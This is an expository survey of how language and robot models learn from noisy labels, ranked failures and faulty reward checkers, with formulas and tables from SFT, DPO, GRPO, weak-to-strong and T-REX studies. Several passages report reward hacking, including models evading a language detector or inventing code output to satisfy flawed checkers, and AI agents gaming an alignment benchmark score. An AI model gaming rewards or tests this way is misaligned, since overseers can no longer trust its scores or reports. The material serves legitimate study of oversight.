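# What models learn about intended behavior from deliberately bad or random examples

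## Kinds of bad example and ways of learning from them

Developers train machine-learning models largely on examples, such as labeled photographs, recordings of a person steering a robot arm, and questions with written answers. Many of these examples are flawed because labelers make mistakes, operators drop things, and the answers in a language model's training data often come from another model (the generator) that gets some of them wrong. A model trained on such data sometimes copies the flaws and sometimes still learns the intended behavior, which is what its developers want it to do rather than what the examples literally show.

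In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used answers from weaker models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, in two ways. The model initially averaged 63.9 on eight standard tests. Training it to reproduce the answers lowered the average to 56.1, while training it to prefer the same answers to even worse ones raised the average to 64.5. Knowing what can be wrong with an example and how each training method uses it helps explain the difference.

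### What can be wrong with an example

A *poor but sincere attempt* is the result of trying to do the task and falling short, such as a pupil's sum that is set up correctly but has a mistake in the last line. *Random behavior* has no aim, as when noise makes a robot arm jerk or a script picks an answer at random. A *wrong label* spoils only half of the example, since a sharp photograph of a cat labeled "dog" still shows what a cat looks like. A *rejected response* is one that a person or a program judged worse than another response. It can still be excellent, because the judgment only ranks the two responses and doesn't measure how good either one is.

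Failed attempts and random behavior contain different mistakes, though they can look alike in a dataset. *WorldGuide* (2026), a method for training robots, uses both. Noisy controls, randomly placed objects and scripted errors produce coarse mistakes, such as knocked-over objects. Half-trained versions of the robot's controller produce subtler ones, such as a missed grasp or an early release. These near misses differ from successes only in small details that determine whether the task succeeds.

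Mistakes can also be random or systematic. Random errors are independent of the input and of each other, while systematic errors recur in the same kind of case, so a model can learn them as a pattern. Suppose a hundred people answer a question whose right answer is 4, and sixty get it wrong. If the wrong answers are scattered over twenty other numbers, each of those numbers gets about three votes, and 4 is still the most common answer by far. If all sixty people make the same slip and write 5, then 5 is the most common answer, even though the share of wrong answers is the same.

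Even scattered errors do some harm to a model that reproduces the proportions in its data. Such a model would answer 4 if it always gave its most likely answer, but only 40% of the time if it sampled answers according to their probabilities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the systematic version of the problem. If half of all people believe some misconception, developers may want a language model to know about it, but not to assert it in half of its answers.

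### Telling the learner that an example is bad

Training treats an unlabeled bad example the same as a good one. Adding a label in words works less well than one might expect. In the robot experiments of *LEAF* (2026), a controller trained on successes and failures, with the outcome written into each instruction, did worse on most of the reported measures than one trained for as many steps on successes alone, even though the researchers asked for "Outcome: success" at test time. *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (2024) reports a similar result for a language model trained on chat sessions. Adding failed sessions to the successful ones made the results worse, and labeling each session as a success or failure changed little. One suggested reason is that the model writes a session piece by piece, and nothing near the beginning commits it to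 a session that will succeed.

Labels can fail outside training as well. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) covers six small language models that call software tools. After a failed call and its error message entered the transcript, all six became more likely to write that exact call again. The models' most likely output reproduced the failed call word for word on 19% of items, against 0% before the failure. The error message itself had a small effect, but having the failed text in the transcript had a much larger one.

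The alternative is to include the label in the training objective, so that training lowers the probability of an example marked bad, either in absolute terms or relative to something else. The common training methods differ mainly in whether they can do this.

### What each method optimizes

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a prompt $x$, a model with parameters $\theta$ produces a response $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens.

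**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** takes a demonstration, an example of someone or something performing the task, and makes it more probable. Training maximizes

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. No term in the formula refers to quality. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, treat SFT as imitation of an expert whose rewards the learner never observes. They show that maximizing likelihood can fail even when every demonstration is correct, if questions have several acceptable answers. In robotics and other control tasks the same method goes by the name of behavior cloning. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, contrast it with inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to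 recover the hidden objective behind a demonstration instead of the movements themselves.

**Preference learning** starts from a preference pair: two responses to one prompt, one marked chosen ($y_w$) and the other rejected ($y_l$). The usual assumption about where the marks come from is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and sets

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

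where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Only the difference in scores counts. A response with score 2 beats one with score 1 about 73% of the time, and so does a response with score 102 against one with 101. The quality gap, meaning how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one, therefore does all the work in this model, and absolute quality does none.

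Developers can fit a separate network to predict these scores. This is a reward model, and its training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs. They then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting away from a frozen starting copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate network. The best possible model under that penalized objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the score gives

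$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO). Write $\Delta_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the log-ratio of a response, which measures how far training has raised or lowered its log-probability. The loss for one pair is then

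$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)]\big).$$

Training is designed to widen the gap between the two log-ratios, and it gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

**Reinforcement learning from a reward** needs no demonstrations. The model answers the same question several times, a reward function scores the answers, and training reinforces those that beat the average. In the widely used version called GRPO, a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ gives answer $i$ the advantage

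$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. The reward can come from a reward model or, where a program can check the answer, from a simple rule. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training with checkable answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, applied it to a base model with no SFT stage, drawing 16 answers per question. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. They did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because, in large-scale training, models find ways to score well on them without answering well.

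Developers often run the methods in sequence. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (2025) scored 66.2 on the 2025 edition of the same competition after SFT, 70.7 after DPO and 72.5 after reinforcement learning.

### One question, three answers

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a child's sum as an example. Alice has 3 apples, buys 2 and gives 1 away, so the right answer is 4. A nearly right answer is 5, which leaves out the apple she gave away, and a random answer might be 71. The table below uses invented probabilities for a model's answers before training and treats each answer as a single token. The SFT column shows how strongly one update pushes up the answer's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The last column assumes a group of eight sampled answers with two 4s,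 five 5s and one 71, and a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Answer | Probability before training | SFT push if this answer is the demonstration | Advantage in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (right) | 0.25 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 5 (nearly right) | 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.58 |
| 71 (random) | 0.01 | +0.99 | −0.58 |

SFT raises the probability of whichever answer it trains on. The push equals one minus the answer's current probability, so it is strongest for 71, the least likely of the three. If all three answers appeared equally often in the data, then with enough training the model would give each one a third of the time.

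DPO trains on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, and both can be wrong. For a sum whose correct answer is 4, the chosen answer might be 5 and the rejected answer 71. Training starts from the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, as it would be if the chosen answer were correct. The loss then falls as the probability of 5 grows relative to that of 71. The formula doesn't determine whether the model learns to answer 5 or learns to do the sum rather than ignore it, in which case moving further in that direction may lead it to 4.

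It also doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer becomes more likely. The log-probability of 5 can rise by at most 0.51 before the answer becomes certain, while that of 71 can fall without limit. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) identifies this difference as a reason why the rejected response can dominate training. If the probability of 5 dropped to 0.30 and that of 71 dropped to a hundredth of its old value, the loss would still go down, and the freed probability could go to 4 or to anything else.

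Pairing 4 with 5 expresses exactly what the trainers want, but training on such a pair could make the right answer less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models with DPO on single prompts with one-token answers and saw the preferred answer's probability fall by 0.21 to 0.96. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely. They attribute the effect to pairs of answers that the model represents in similar ways, and a right answer and a near miss, written out in full, could easily be such a pair.

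Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward gives 5 and 71 the same reward. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that in GRPO all incorrect answers to a question share one advantage, so a near miss gets no credit for being closer. If all eight answers in a group were wrong, every advantage would be zero, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that such a group contributes nothing to the update. The model also learns only from answers it produces itself. If it gave the answer 71 with probability 0.01, that answer would appear in about one in thirteen groups of eight.

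A model can learn a good deal from penalties on wrong answers. When Zhu and colleagues penalized wrong answers and never reinforced right ones, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of competition problems rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, close to the 76.3% that full GRPO reached. By their calculation, this works because penalizing one answer raises the logits of the others in proportion to the probabilities they already have. What a bad example teaches under this method therefore depends heavily on what the model already considers likely. For example, if a model considers 4 twenty-five times as likely as 71, penalizing 5 raises the logit of 4 twenty-five times as much as that of 71. Penalizing 71 mostly raises 5, the wrong answer the model already favors.

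### Goal, world and source

Failed examples can show what the trainers want when someone compares them. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) describes two stretches of behavior that both fail to reach a target, one moving toward it and the other away. A reward given only for reaching the target would be zero for both, but a person who prefers the first reveals where the target is.

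Examples also show what happens after an action, regardless of who took it or why. If a robot knocks over a cup, the example is a poor demonstration but still accurately records how the cup fell. *WorldGuide* uses failures this way to train a network that predicts the results of actions. When trained only on expert behavior, such a network tends to predict success for actions that would fail.

An example can also teach a model about its source. The answer 5 is evidence that whoever wrote it tends to skip the last step, and a learner that kept track of this could discount the error. SFT on unmarked answers has no built-in way to separate learning about the source from imitating it, because predicting the source and behaving like it are the same task. Rafailov and colleagues want a coding assistant to understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but to write code like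 the rare good programmer in its data.

Researchers have proposed five broad accounts of how a model can learn intended behavior from bad examples. The oldest, a statistical account, is that random errors cancel out over many examples, while the model copies systematic errors. A second is that the model learns from the difference between a better and a worse example, however good or bad either one is. A third comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a model learns from a fixed record of past behavior without new trials. The model can use bad data to learn how the world works because a separate reward defines the goal. A fourth is that examples mainly bring out abilities the model already has, so even poor ones may be enough. In the fifth, the learner infers who gave an example and why, then acts on that inference instead of copying the example.

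## First view: random errors cancel and systematic errors are copied

In the statistical account, a model trained to minimize its error over a dataset ends up predicting something near the average of the labels it saw for each kind of input. Random errors pull this average in different directions, so they tend to cancel. Systematic errors shift it in one direction, and the model learns the shift along with everything else because nothing in the training data marks it as an error.

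### How flipped labels weaken the signal

Take a task with two classes, such as spam (+1) and legitimate mail (−1). Let $y$ be the right label for an email and $\tilde y$ the label in the dataset. Suppose each label flips with probability $\eta$, whatever the email says and whatever happens to the other labels. Among emails whose right label is $y$, the average recorded label is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde y \mid y] = (1-\eta)\,y + \eta\,(-y) = (1-2\eta)\,y.$$

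The flips shrink the signal by the factor $1-2\eta$. As long as $\eta$ is below one half, the signal keeps its direction.

A learner that averages $n$ labels sees this weaker signal plus random scatter, whose standard deviation is at most $1/\sqrt{n}$. To keep the signal $c$ standard deviations away from zero, the learner needs $1-2\eta \ge c/\sqrt{n}$, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{c^2}{(1-2\eta)^2}.$$

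The number of examples therefore grows roughly as $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. The estimate is rough because labels scatter less when few of them flip.

| Share of labels flipped ($\eta$) | Signal left ($1-2\eta$) | Examples needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | about 2.8 times |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 0.5 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | about 6 times, to learn the opposite rule |

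If a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, a model needs 2,800 emails to learn as much as it would from 1,000 correctly labeled ones. If two fifths are flipped, it needs 25,000. If half are flipped, the labels contain no information about the emails. When more than half are flipped, the data supports the wrong rule, and a dataset with 70% of its labels flipped supports it as strongly as one with 30% flipped supports the right rule.

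Dana Angluin and Philip Laird worked out the theory of such random flips in 1988, and Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues extended it in 2013 to flip rates that differ between classes. Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, cite both for the rule that the noise rate $\eta$ must stay below 0.5. That limit applies to two classes. With $k$ classes and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, each wrong label has a share of $\eta/(k-1)$, and the right label stays the most common until $\eta$ reaches $(k-1)/k$, which is 90% for ten classes.

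### Errors that depend on the class or the input

Labelers rarely make both kinds of mistake equally often. In *class-dependent* noise, the flip rate differs between classes. Now code spam as 1 and legitimate mail as 0. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of legitimate mail labeled as spam, and $\rho^-$ the share of spam labeled as legitimate. The average recorded label becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde y \mid y] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,y.$$

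*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, applies this formula to programs that grade a model's answers. When both rates equal $\eta$, the coefficient of $y$ is again $1-2\eta$.

Unequal error rates can mislead a learner even when plenty of signal is left. Suppose labelers miss 60% of spam and wrongly flag 10% of legitimate mail. The factor is then 0.3, but most spam is labeled "legitimate", so a model that predicts the most common label lets everything through. Spam is still labeled "spam" more often than legitimate mail is, 40% of the time against 10%. Anyone who knows the two rates can lower the threshold for flagging mail from 50% to 25%, or correct the training loss as Natarajan and colleagues did. This correction divides by the factor, so it magnifies the scatter when the factor is small.

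In *input-dependent* noise, the flip rate varies with the content of the example. Suppose newsletters make up 10% of mail, and labelers mark every newsletter as spam but make no other mistakes. The overall error rate is 10%, but the flip rate for newsletters is 100%. A model trained on these labels will mark newsletters as spam, and more data from the same labelers will make it more confident in this mistake. The overall error rate is therefore a poor predictor of what a model will learn from a dataset.

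### Memorizing random labels and learning anyway

Two results from 2017 seemed to conflict. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found that deep networks could memorize completely random labels for a training set of images. David Rolnick and colleagues found that networks could still learn when wrong labels vastly outnumbered right ones. On handwritten digits, accuracy stayed above 90% with 100 randomly labeled images for every correctly labeled one.

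The second result is possible because the correct digit still gets the most labels on average. A hundred random labels spread over ten digits give each digit about ten, and the clean label brings the correct digit to about eleven. With enough images, this small lead is reliable. Rolnick and colleagues needed larger datasets as the clean labels became more diluted.

Both results can hold because the network memorizes labels for its training images, but its accuracy is measured on new ones. A large network can store an arbitrary label for one odd photograph and still respond to the features that most photographs of a "7" share. The order of learning also matters, because correct labels push the network's parameters in a common direction and their effects add up quickly, while the network has to learn each random label separately. Li and Sen trace this observation to work from 2020, which found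 that networks learn the clean pattern before they memorize the noisy labels. Stopping training early, or using so much data that the network sees each example only a few times, keeps much of what the network learns about the clean pattern and avoids much of the memorization.

The same can happen in reinforcement learning. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on math problems, half of which had wrong reference answers. Early in training, the model's most common answer became correct on over 60% of problems, with little difference between the two halves. Later, accuracy on the mislabeled half fell behind. The researchers attribute the early gains on mislabeled problems to shared parameters, since learning to solve the correctly labeled problems also helps with the others. They then replaced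 a reference answer whenever the model had settled on a different one and was giving it increasingly often. This raised the average score on six math tests from 35.5 to 41.9.

### Wrong labels in language-model training

Li and Sen fine-tuned three language models on datasets with errors in 20%, 30% or 40% of the examples. In one task, an example of the two-class case, the models judged whether a review was positive or negative. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

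| Model | Clean data | 20% of labels flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped | Typos in 40% of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |

The sharp fall at 40% fits a theory in which the amount of data needed rises steeply as the error rate approaches one half. Typos do almost no harm because they don't change the labels. But Llama-2 did better with 30% of the labels flipped than with none, so small differences in the table mean little. Li and Sen also cite earlier work in which BERT, an older language model, was robust to artificial random errors but did much worse with realistic, input-dependent ones.

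Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared random and patterned errors at the same rate. Their model, which has about 395 million parameters, reads a message and picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a ticket. Another language model wrote all 2,818 training examples. With clean labels, accuracy was 86.9%. Changing 10% of the labels at random made no detectable difference, but changing 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points and changing 40% lowered it by 8.7.

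The researchers then changed 20% of the labels in a patterned way, always replacing an option with the one that clean models most often confused it with. This lowered the score by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as random errors at the same rate. For a question with twelve options, random errors at 20% give each wrong option less than 2% of the labels, while patterned errors give one wrong option all 20%. The right option is still the most common label in both cases, so the theory predicts that the model will learn more slowly, because the smaller lead takes more data to detect, but won't fully copy the mistake.

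They estimate that the full dataset was worth about 1,098 clean examples with 20% random errors, but only about 455 with patterned errors. With random errors, 2.6 noisy examples therefore replaced one clean one. That is close to the 2.8 the two-class formula gives, but the match may be luck, because most of the questions had three or more options and each noisy figure comes from a single run.

Real machine-made labels seem to contain some systematic errors. When a model from another family labeled the test questions, it disagreed with the original labels on 3.5% of them. In 16 of its 33 disagreements on multiple-choice questions (48%), it chose the option that clean models tended to confuse with the original label. Picking a wrong option at random would have matched that option 27% of the time.

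### Answer-checkers that make mistakes

The program that checks answers in reinforcement learning can reject right ones or accept wrong ones. If these errors are random, the earlier formula applies, with $\rho^+$ now the share of wrong answers accepted and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers rejected. The signal shrinks to $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ times its original size. The formula's constant term, $\rho^+$, drops out because training compares each answer with the average of its group.

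Some models tolerate a great deal of this noise. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a math test rose from 4.8% to 72.0% when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, and to 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. With half the rewards reversed, models learned nothing, as the formula predicts. But the formula fails in other cases. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were reversed, though by the formula this should only have slowed its learning. Puzzlingly, wholly random rewards have also improved some models.

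Patterned mistakes behave differently here than in a fixed dataset because the model produces its own training examples. If the checker accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the model can produce more of them, and the error rate climbs. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by building faults into a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756.

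Random mistakes and patterned rejections both mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, one of the two models learned to answer in Chinese. The other added repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

Wrongly accepted answers did more damage. When the checker accepted anything close to the right number, nearly every wrong answer earned a reward by about step 50, and progress stopped. A checker that accepted any answer containing "Certainly" had a similar effect, and final accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model trained on "Certainly" put the word in front of mostly sound arithmetic, while the one trained on "python" wrote imitation code and made up the code's output. The damage depended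 on how often the rewarded habit appeared at the start and whether it went together with right answers.

One variation almost directly tests whether errors cancel. The checker had accepted near misses on both sides of the right number, and the researchers made it accept them on only one side. The checker then made fewer mistakes, but the results were worse, especially for one of the two models. The researchers suggest that one-sided acceptance steadily pushes the model toward answers that are too high or too low.

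A patterned error does little harm if the model never finds it. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of programming tasks with incomplete tests, in which wrong programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points but accuracy on new problems hardly changed. Yang and colleagues similarly distinguish wrong reference answers that the model is unlikely to produce from those that match its own mistakes. When 90% of the references were text the model was unlikely to produce, its average on the math tests still rose from 24.8 to 36.2. The model received no rewards on those problems, so the improvement came from the other 10%. When the wrong references were mistakes the model itself had made, training rewarded them and the average fell to 21.7.

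### A strong student with a weak supervisor

These results suggest that whether an error counts as systematic depends partly on the learner. *Weak-to-strong generalization* is the best-known test of that idea. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on the small model's labels. They did this to study how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Their measure is the performance gap recovered,

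$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}},$$

where the ceiling is what the large model achieves with correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

At first sight, the statistical account predicts a PGR of zero. A weak model's errors depend on the input and are repeatable, so a student with unlimited data should learn to reproduce them. In the experiments, however, the students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of it with the smallest supervisors, but over 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. When predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

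The students still copied some errors. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, and when a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. This resembles a pattern from research on noisy labels, in which models learn from the correct labels early and memorize the wrong ones later. But larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting another model's errors from limited data.

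They tested this by training simple classifiers on a larger model's internal representation of science questions and varying how easily the student could copy the supervisor's errors. When the supervisor used a subset of the features available to the student, the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly and hardly improved on its accuracy. When the labels were equally accurate but had random errors, the student did much better than its labels. In a third version, they added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could reproduce. The student filtered out the added errors but kept the supervisor's own mistakes, so it recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy.

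An even simpler change removed the benefit from the language tasks. The researchers added the supervisor's answer to the text of every question, so that the student could imitate it just by reading, and the PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. This matters for the research's original purpose because a very capable model may predict human mistakes far better than these students predicted a small model's mistakes.

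Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a precise version of the idea for a simple kind of learner. Imagine a student that can only draw straight lines and a supervisor whose labels follow the right line plus a wiggle. The student can't draw the wiggle, so it averages it away. If the supervisor's line is too steep, the student copies the slope in full. In general, split the supervisor's error $e$ into a part the student can represent, $e_\parallel$, and a part it can't, $e_\perp$, and split the true answer $f$ in the same way. The average squared errors are then

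$$\text{supervisor: } \|e_\parallel\|^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2, \qquad \text{student: } \|e_\parallel\|^2 + \|f_\perp\|^2.$$

The student has a lower error than its supervisor when the supervisor error it filters out is larger than the part of the truth it misses. In one example from the paper, the supervisors in two settings both have an average squared error of 5, while the student's is 3 in one setting and 6 in the other.

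The formulas assume squared error and a linear learner, so they describe large language models only by analogy. Li and Cai do cite experimental support from Goel and colleagues (2025). *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* studied twelve pairs of weak and strong models and found that the gain depends on how the two models' knowledge differs, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy.

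Other theories explain differently how the student filters out the teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists explanations based on the student's greater capacity, stronger regularization (a penalty that discourages complicated fits), or stopping training before the student learns the errors. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculate that in one type of simple network the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's. They also identify conditions under which the student gains nothing. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines a common failure of the method, in which the teacher and the data share a misleading pattern, such as a link between the label and a demographic group.

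Changing the training loss can also reduce copying. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. The term relies on the student already having better answers than the supervisor's, which is closer to the view that examples bring out existing abilities.

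More recent gains have been large but fragile. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people spent a week on methods from earlier research and reached a PGR of 0.23 with small open models. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 in five more days. The agents also gamed the score in ways Anthropic had not anticipated, and the improvement disappeared in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

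### Detecting a shared error

More labels from the same source can't reveal a systematic error, and neither can agreement between several sources that share it. Li and Cai show why with a short piece of algebra. If supervisor $j$ gives the label $g_j = f + e_j$, then adding any function $h$ to the truth and subtracting it from every error leaves all the labels unchanged:

$$g_j = (f + h) + (e_j - h).$$

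No amount of unlabeled data can distinguish the two possibilities. Disagreements between supervisors show how their errors differ, but don't reveal an error they all share. A limited number of correct labels can show which possibility is true, and in this analysis the number needed depends on how much is still uncertain rather than on the student's size.

The same limit applies to faulty checkers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the information available during training is in general not enough to detect wrong answers that the checker accepts. They propose auditing some answers separately. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, using a correct checker on every tenth step got training past most of the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required one on every second step.

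The statistical account can also explain why Llama-3.1-8B got worse after training to reproduce weaker models' answers in the experiment by Geng and colleagues described earlier. A written answer contains its author's habits throughout, and they are regular enough for a model to copy. But averaging can't explain why the same answers improved the model when training paired them with even worse ones.

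## Second view: the difference between better and worse is the lesson

Suppose two archers both miss a target to the left, one by three meters and the other by two. The average of their shots is still two and a half meters to the left, because both err in the same direction. But anyone told that the second shot was closer can infer that the target is to the right of the midpoint between the arrows. The comparison gives a direction that neither arrow gives alone, but not a distance.

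In the second account, a model learns from comparisons between better and worse examples. Two poor examples can point toward a good one if the learner knows which is worse. Researchers first tested this idea on robots and video games, where they can measure how much better a learner performs than its examples, and later applied it to language models.

### Matching successes and moving away from failures

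Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the objective behind a demonstration. A common version describes each run of a task by a list of features, such as how long it takes and how close a robot comes to people, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features. The learner then looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose average features match those of the demonstrations. Many policies can match them, and the maximum-entropy version picks the most random one to assume as little as possible beyond the data.

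This version has no use for failed runs, and successful ones leave gaps. Demonstrations for robot navigation are mostly successes and cover few unsafe situations, as Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, point out. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse reinforcement learning from failure*, brought the failures in. In the form that Osa and colleagues give, the method maximizes

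$$H(\pi) + \sum_k w_k z_k - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2, \qquad z_k = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{fail}}[\phi_k].$$

Here $H(\pi)$ measures how random the policy's actions are, $z_k$ is the difference between the policy and the failed runs on feature $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that difference. The policy must also match the successful runs on average. The last term keeps the weights small. Its strength $\lambda$ starts high and falls step by step, so the learner fits the successes first and learns from the failures later.

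Suppose a robot passes people at an average distance of one meter in its successful runs and 30 centimeters in its failed runs, while both kinds of run take twenty seconds. The failures then add information about distance but not time. On simulated and real-robot data, Shiarlis and colleagues found that adding failures made their method converge faster and generalize better, especially when successes were scarce.

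In 2011, Daniel Grollman and Aude Billard published an earlier method, which learned from the failed attempts of a person who could not perform the task. Someone first had to sort the failures by whether they overshot or undershot the goal. Later methods replaced this sorting with a simple ranking.

### Learning a reward from a ranking

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX that needs no successful runs at all. It takes runs ranked from worst to best and trains a network to assign a reward $\hat r(s)$ to each state $s$, so that better runs get higher totals. If $\tau_j$ is the better of two runs and $\tau_i$ the worse, the loss is

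$$-\log \frac{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s \in \tau_i} \hat r(s) + \exp \sum_{s \in \tau_j} \hat r(s)}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a run's total reward as the score. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximize the learned reward.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, which limits the learner to about the demonstrator's level. T-REX instead infers a reward that explains why some runs rank above others. Suppose three robots cover two, five and eight meters in the same time. A reward for forward speed fits the ranking, and a policy that maximizes it will run faster than all three.

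The ranking is also consistent with a reward that rises up to the eight-meter pace and falls beyond it. The three runs can't rule this out, so the learned reward depends on which functions the network tends to fit. T-REX makes odd fits less likely by comparing thousands of short snippets cut from the runs, which gives the network many constraints to satisfy at once.

For each of eight Atari games, the researchers took twelve runs from programs at various early stages of training. They hid the on-screen score from the reward network. The table shows results for five of the games, alongside those of a method that imitated the same runs.

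| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, but not always because it had found the right objective. On Breakout and Beam Rider, the learned reward also tracked the true scores of runs that were much better than any in the training data. On Pong, the learned reward favored long games over winning ones. On Q*bert, it tracked the true scores poorly. The huge score there came from repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that no demonstration contained.

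T-REX can work even when the ranking contains some mistakes. On a simulated hopping robot, the only task where the researchers varied the error rate, performance held up until about 15% of pairs were in the wrong order. Paid online workers ranked between 63% and 88% of pairs correctly, yet T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. Ranking a program's runs by when it produced them during training also worked on most of the robot tasks, because later runs tend to be better.

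### Getting a ranking by adding noise

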